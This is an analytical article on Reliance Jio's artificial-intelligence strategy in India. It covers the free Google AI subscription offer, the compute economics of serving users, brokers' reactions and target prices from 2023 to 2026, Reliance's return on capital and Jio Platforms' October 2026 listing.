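The government chose Sarvam in April 2025 to build a model from scratch. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, the company presented two, with 30 billion and 105 billion weights. Chariot, another of the first four teams chosen, released two Chariot-1 models on 26 November 2026, both trained from scratch in India. One is a language model, and the other turns text into speech in English and 10 Indian languages. Chariot's shared alphabet reportedly improves performance in Indian languages by 5% to 8% for the same amount of computing.

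IIT Bombay, where Jio had discussed Bharat GPT, also hosts BharatGen, a separate government-backed project. The science minister, Jitendra Singh, has called BharatGen India's first "sovereign" multilingual language model that also handles other media, according to the Department of Science and Technology's *Dr. Jitendra Singh hails "BharatGen"*.

Chariot's reported gains are in efficiency and do not show that its model can match the best American or Chinese models. Still, these projects suggest that a lack of computing or talent in India is probably not why Reliance has no model of its own. Reliance is far richer than any of these start-ups and had access to Nvidia's cloud from 2023. It more likely decided that using Google's and Meta's models was quicker and cheaper. That is a sensible commercial choice for a company whose main strength is reaching customers, but it leaves most of the work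 of building Indian models, which Ambani wanted Jio to lead, to others.

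## Reaching every user, and how analysts judged the plan

The main AI product Jio has given the public is 18 free months of Google's paid AI plan. The offer opened in October 2025, and Jio closed it to new customers in November 2026. Reliance's own consumer AI services do not seem to have launched by early December. Ambani's argument that Jio can still reach everyone is based on what it did with mobile broadband.

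### The broadband precedent

According to The Economist, Ambani enters a market by spending heavily on first-rate infrastructure, subsidising the service to win customers, and accepting losses while his rivals suffer. When Jio launched in 2016, India had more than ten mobile operators, data was expensive and most customers relied on voice calls. Jio gave data away for months and then charged much less than other operators had. It also added television, films, music and cloud storage at little or no cost.

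The brokerage Bernstein estimates that Indian mobile-data prices fell by 95% between 2016 and 2019. By 2019 Jio had grown from no subscribers to more than 370 million, and only three main operators remained. Some of the fall in prices would probably have happened anyway as 4G networks spread, but more slowly.

Jio's lowest prices did not last. In 2023 the brokerage JM Financial expected Jio's average revenue per user to grow by 10% a year until 2028, or about 60% in all (Nahar, 2023, *Reliance Industries shares at Rs 2,920?*). Its reasons included the industry's structure and need for investment. Some of this kind of growth comes from customers buying bigger plans, but an operator with few rivals can also raise prices. If Ambani also launches AI at low prices, those prices could rise later.

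Ambani's claim in August 2023 that Jio had "delivered" broadband to everyone is fair if it refers to the network. *AGM takeaways* (Mehta and Thakur, 2023), a note to clients of the brokerage BOB Capital Markets, reports that Jio had launched 5G in more than 96% of India's census towns within nine months. But the claim left out the 250 million Indians still on 2G phones, about 18% of the population. They were other operators' customers, because Jio runs only 4G and 5G networks. To bring them online, Jio had to persuade them to change both phone and operator.

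Jio was connecting homes to broadband too slowly to meet its target. It wanted to reach 100 million homes in three years, which would take about 91,000 new connections a day, but it was adding only 15,000. Ambani expected AirFiber, a home service that uses the 5G network instead of a cable, to raise the rate to 150,000 a day. The word "delivered" was therefore a better description of broadband's availability than of how many people had it.

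### How AI differs from mobile data

When a phone mast has spare capacity, carrying one more gigabyte costs the operator almost nothing, so Jio could cut its prices and spread the cost of its network over far more traffic. But a language model has to do new computation for every answer, so 20 times as many answers need nearly 20 times as much chip time. Better chips and more efficient models reduce the cost of each answer, but a generated video or a long task for an AI agent needs much more computing than a short reply.

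Reliance would probably have enough computing capacity to give all its customers simple text answers. If each of 500 million subscribers asked ten questions a day and got 500 tokens in reply each time, the system would have to produce about 29 million tokens a second. That is about 145 tokens a second for each of the 200,000 H100-equivalents that the first 120 MW at Jamnagar could support. An H100 running a mid-sized model for many users at once can usually manage several times that, which leaves room for busy hours. This spare capacity would shrink quickly if people wanted video or agents, or if Reliance rented the same chips to businesses.

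Ownership is a bigger difference. Jio controlled the network it used to undercut its rivals, whereas the free AI plan belongs to Google, which can sell subscriptions directly to Jio's customers once their 18 free months end. Until then, the offer gives customers a reason to stay on a more expensive Jio phone plan, but Jio is helping to build Google's audience as well as its own.

Jio also can't undercut competitors who charge nothing. On 4 November 2025, OpenAI began giving Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go, one of its paid plans, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). Jio's rival Airtel has offered its customers Perplexity Pro, a paid AI search service. In 2016 Jio could outlast small phone companies that had little money. OpenAI and Google can bear losses for much longer than those companies could, and Google is Jio's supplier.

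### What users have been offered

The first offer, in August 2024, was mostly cloud storage. Ambani promised Jio customers up to 100 gigabytes free, starting that autumn, under the name Jio AI-Cloud. AI features can help people search and sort their files, but storage by itself is not AI, and Jio had already included cloud storage in its 2016 launch package.

The Google offer gave people much more. Jio put its value at about ₹35,100, or ₹1,950 a month. According to the Hindi news site Pratahkal (2026), customers had to be over 18, have an unlimited 5G plan costing at least ₹349, and claim the offer through the MyJio app. These conditions excluded children, people without a 5G phone and customers on Jio's cheapest plans.

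Customers also have to stay on such a plan to keep the subscription. Indian phone plans at this price typically last 28 days, so 18 months takes about 20 payments, or close to ₹7,000. That is a good deal for someone who would have bought the plan anyway, but someone on a cheaper plan has to pay the difference to get the "free" AI.

Pratahkal still described the offer as open on 29 October 2026. Mathrubhumi's *ജിയോ റീചാർജിൽ വൻ മാറ്റം* (2026) reported that by 15 November Jio had ended it for prepaid customers and replaced it with Canva, a graphic-design service. *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users* (Chouhan, 2026) reports that customers who had already activated the Google plan keep it for their full 18 months if they continue to meet the conditions. Canva has some AI tools, but it is no substitute for a general assistant. New Jio customers can still use the basic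 versions of Gemini or ChatGPT, which are available to anyone with a smartphone, regardless of carrier.

The earliest subscriptions run out in April 2027 and the last in about May 2028. Google's plan would then cost customers ₹1,950 a month, more than five times as much as the ₹349 phone plan, while ChatGPT Go renews at ₹399. Google may well offer a discount, but most of Jio's customers are unlikely to pay anything near the full price.

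The call agent and the health, learning and farming services that Reliance announced in June 2026 fit the pledge better, but none appears to have launched. Speech matters a lot because it could help people who read little or find apps difficult.

Jio's network reaches most of India, and more than 500 million people subscribe to it. That is roughly a third of the population, so even an offer to every subscriber would leave out most people. Fewer qualified for the Google plan, and fewer still will have claimed it. Neither Jio nor Google seems to have published either number. Even a large number of activations would not show how many people use the service, since many people claim a free subscription and rarely open it. A more useful figure would be the number of people who use it each month, and how many of them had not used AI before.

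### How brokers responded in 2023

Reliance's shares closed 1.11% lower, at ₹2,442.55, on the day Ambani announced the AI plan, according to Business Today (2023). Santosh Meena, head of research at the brokerage Swastika Investmart, blamed the lack of clear dates for listing the telecoms and retail businesses. The shares fell another 0.8% the next day, but the decline had started before the speech. Reliance lost ₹1.05 trillion of market value, about 6%, between 14 August and the morning after the speech, according to a separate Business Today (2023) report. Analysts told the outlet that the announcements were largely neutral.

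Most brokers still recommended the shares, for reasons that had little to do with AI. CLSA liked the AirFiber launch and the appointment of Ambani's children to the board, while Jefferies also highlighted the succession plan, according to Benzinga. JM Financial thought worries about debt were overdone. ICICI Securities approved of the long-term plan but remained concerned about "muted return ratios", meaning low profits relative to the money invested. IIFL's *Reliance Industries* (2023) also recommended buying, although its analysts felt silence on separating Jio and the retail business "left a void".

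Macquarie was the main sceptic. It expected the shares to underperform and set a target of ₹2,100, well below the market price. It said Ambani had largely repeated medium-term goals that investors already knew, and that the lack of dates for the separate listings would disappoint them. This criticism is a little harsh on the AI passage, since the 2,000 MW figure was a substantial addition, but it fits the meeting as a whole.

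Mehta and Thakur's full note suggests that the brokers said little more about AI than the press summaries reported. It covers the meeting business by business, from biogas to insurance, but has only one line on AI, about Jio's ambition to "democratise access". Its lists of reasons the shares might rise and risks that might make them fall don't mention AI. Bhushan's *PL Stock Report*, for the brokerage Prabhudas Lilladher, opened with biogas plants and AirFiber, despite a headline about "new age technologies". Nahar's round-up does refer to "a transformative AI revolution", a phrase apparently from ICICI Securities.

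The analysts had noticed the AI plan but gave it almost no weight. This was reasonable, because to value a new business an analyst needs some idea of its cost, its revenue and when it will start, and Ambani had supplied none of these for AI. Mehta and Thakur did include renewable energy, for which he had given a budget and dates, as ₹171 of their ₹3,015 target price per share. They also included ₹107 for Jio's digital services in general, which may reflect some hope for AI.

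### What had changed by 2026

Reliance's shares fell 2% after the August 2025 meeting at which Ambani announced Reliance Intelligence, a dedicated AI company, according to telecomlive's *Reliance share price target at ₹1,733?*. Investors were again thinking about Jio's listing. Once they could buy Jio shares directly, they were likely to value Reliance's stake in Jio at less than its market price, as often happens with holding companies.

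The mood was better after the meeting of 19 June 2026. When trading resumed on Monday, Reliance's shares rose as much as 2.7% in early trade, from ₹1,309.50 to ₹1,344.90. Yadav reported that brokers now treated AI as a business with a timetable. CLSA expected the first computing capacity to open by the end of 2026, and Nomura also cited the plan for 120 MW. Yadav's article gives Nomura's date as the end of the 2026 financial year, but that year had ended before June, so Nomura probably meant the calendar year. Reliance has since fallen behind this schedule.

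Nomura still cautioned that the AI business was at an early stage and needed heavy capital spending, and that Reliance had yet to prove it could make money from it. The rise in the shares is weak evidence of what investors thought of the AI plan, because at the same meeting Ambani also announced progress on Jio's listing and renewable energy, and a goal of doubling operating profit in five years.

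Brokers' target prices for Reliance shares from 2023 need to be halved before they are compared with those from 2026, because in October 2024 the company issued one free bonus share for every share that investors held. That doubled the number of shares and roughly halved the price of each without changing what the company was worth. Without the adjustment, the targets wrongly appear to have collapsed.

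| | August 2023, as published | August 2023, adjusted | June 2026 | Change after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLSA target | ₹3,060 | ₹1,530 | ₹1,800 | +18% |
| Jefferies target | ₹2,950 | ₹1,475 | ₹1,675 | +14% |
| Motilal Oswal target | ₹2,920 | ₹1,460 | ₹1,655 | +13% |
| Share price before brokers' notes | ₹2,443 | ₹1,221 | ₹1,310 | +7% |

Brokers had raised their targets modestly over almost three years, and the market price had risen by even less. All three had targets above the market price both times. If investors expected AI to transform Reliance, they had not yet bid up its shares much.

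### Return on capital and the case for backing Ambani

The Economist's main financial doubt about Ambani's ambitions in May 2026 was their cost. Reliance has earned less than 8% a year on its capital over the past decade, below what its lenders and shareholders could expect to earn on comparable investments. Mehta and Thakur similarly put the return at 5.8% in the year to March 2022 and 6.5% in the next, and forecast that it would reach 8% by 2026. Although Jio won an enormous number of customers, the group's profits have not been high relative to what it has spent.

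The AI plan would need capital much faster than Jio did. Reliance has put more than $50 billion into telecoms infrastructure since Jio's launch, or roughly $5 billion a year. The $110 billion Ambani announced for AI comes to almost $16 billion a year over seven years.

The Economist also questioned whether Reliance could become more than a supplier of AI infrastructure. It cited the group's weak record in shopping apps and noted that Jio's streaming service owes its size to a merger with Hotstar, which Disney used to own. It was concerned about the timing too, because the war in Iran had pushed up oil prices, which hurt the refining and petrochemicals businesses that still provide much of Reliance's cash.

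The investment bank Morgan Stanley was more hopeful, expecting a return of about 11% on Reliance's initial AI investments, according to *Mukesh Ambani’s BIG move, likely to invest Rs 1318044000000* (2025). That would be better than the group's usual return, but the forecast covered only the 1 GW data centre in the bank's spending estimate. Outlook Business' *Reliance Investments in AI Infra May Top $12-15 bn* reported that Reliance would itself underwrite only about a quarter of the capacity. Other companies would presumably commit to the rest and take on much of the risk of having too few users.

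Earning 11% on the full ₹10 trillion would be much harder. It would require about ₹1.1 trillion in operating profit each year, slightly more than the whole group made in the year to March 2023. Partners may put in some of the money and take some of the profit. But AI chips lose value within a few years, far sooner than a refinery or a phone mast, so Reliance would have to recover its investment quickly.

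Investors who back Ambani also have a serious argument. He has changed the group before, and oil and chemicals now bring in less than half of its operating profit, down from nearly all of it ten years earlier. One fund manager told The Economist that most investors would rather he reinvested the group's cash than returned it to them. Jio's early losses gave little sign that it would become the world's second-biggest mobile operator by number of users. But the comparison with Jio is strongest for data centres, where Reliance can again use its skill at large construction projects, and weaker for consumer AI, where it depends on a supplier and competes with free products.

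Jio Platforms listed on 28 October 2026, after a record Indian share sale of $3.1 billion. The company was worth $137 billion after its debut, according to The National's *Reliance’s Jio soars on market debut after Indian record $3.1bn IPO* (2026). Sunny's *Jio’s Blockbuster Debut* (2026) reported that the shares opened 21.4% above their issue price. The New Indian Express editorial *Stellar Jio debut can't mask India's AI gaps* (2026), published the day after the listing, warned against reading too much into this success. The group's structure supports that caution, because people who bought Jio shares got a stake in a very large phone company and its AI assistants, but Reliance Intelligence and the Jamnagar data centres belong to the parent company.
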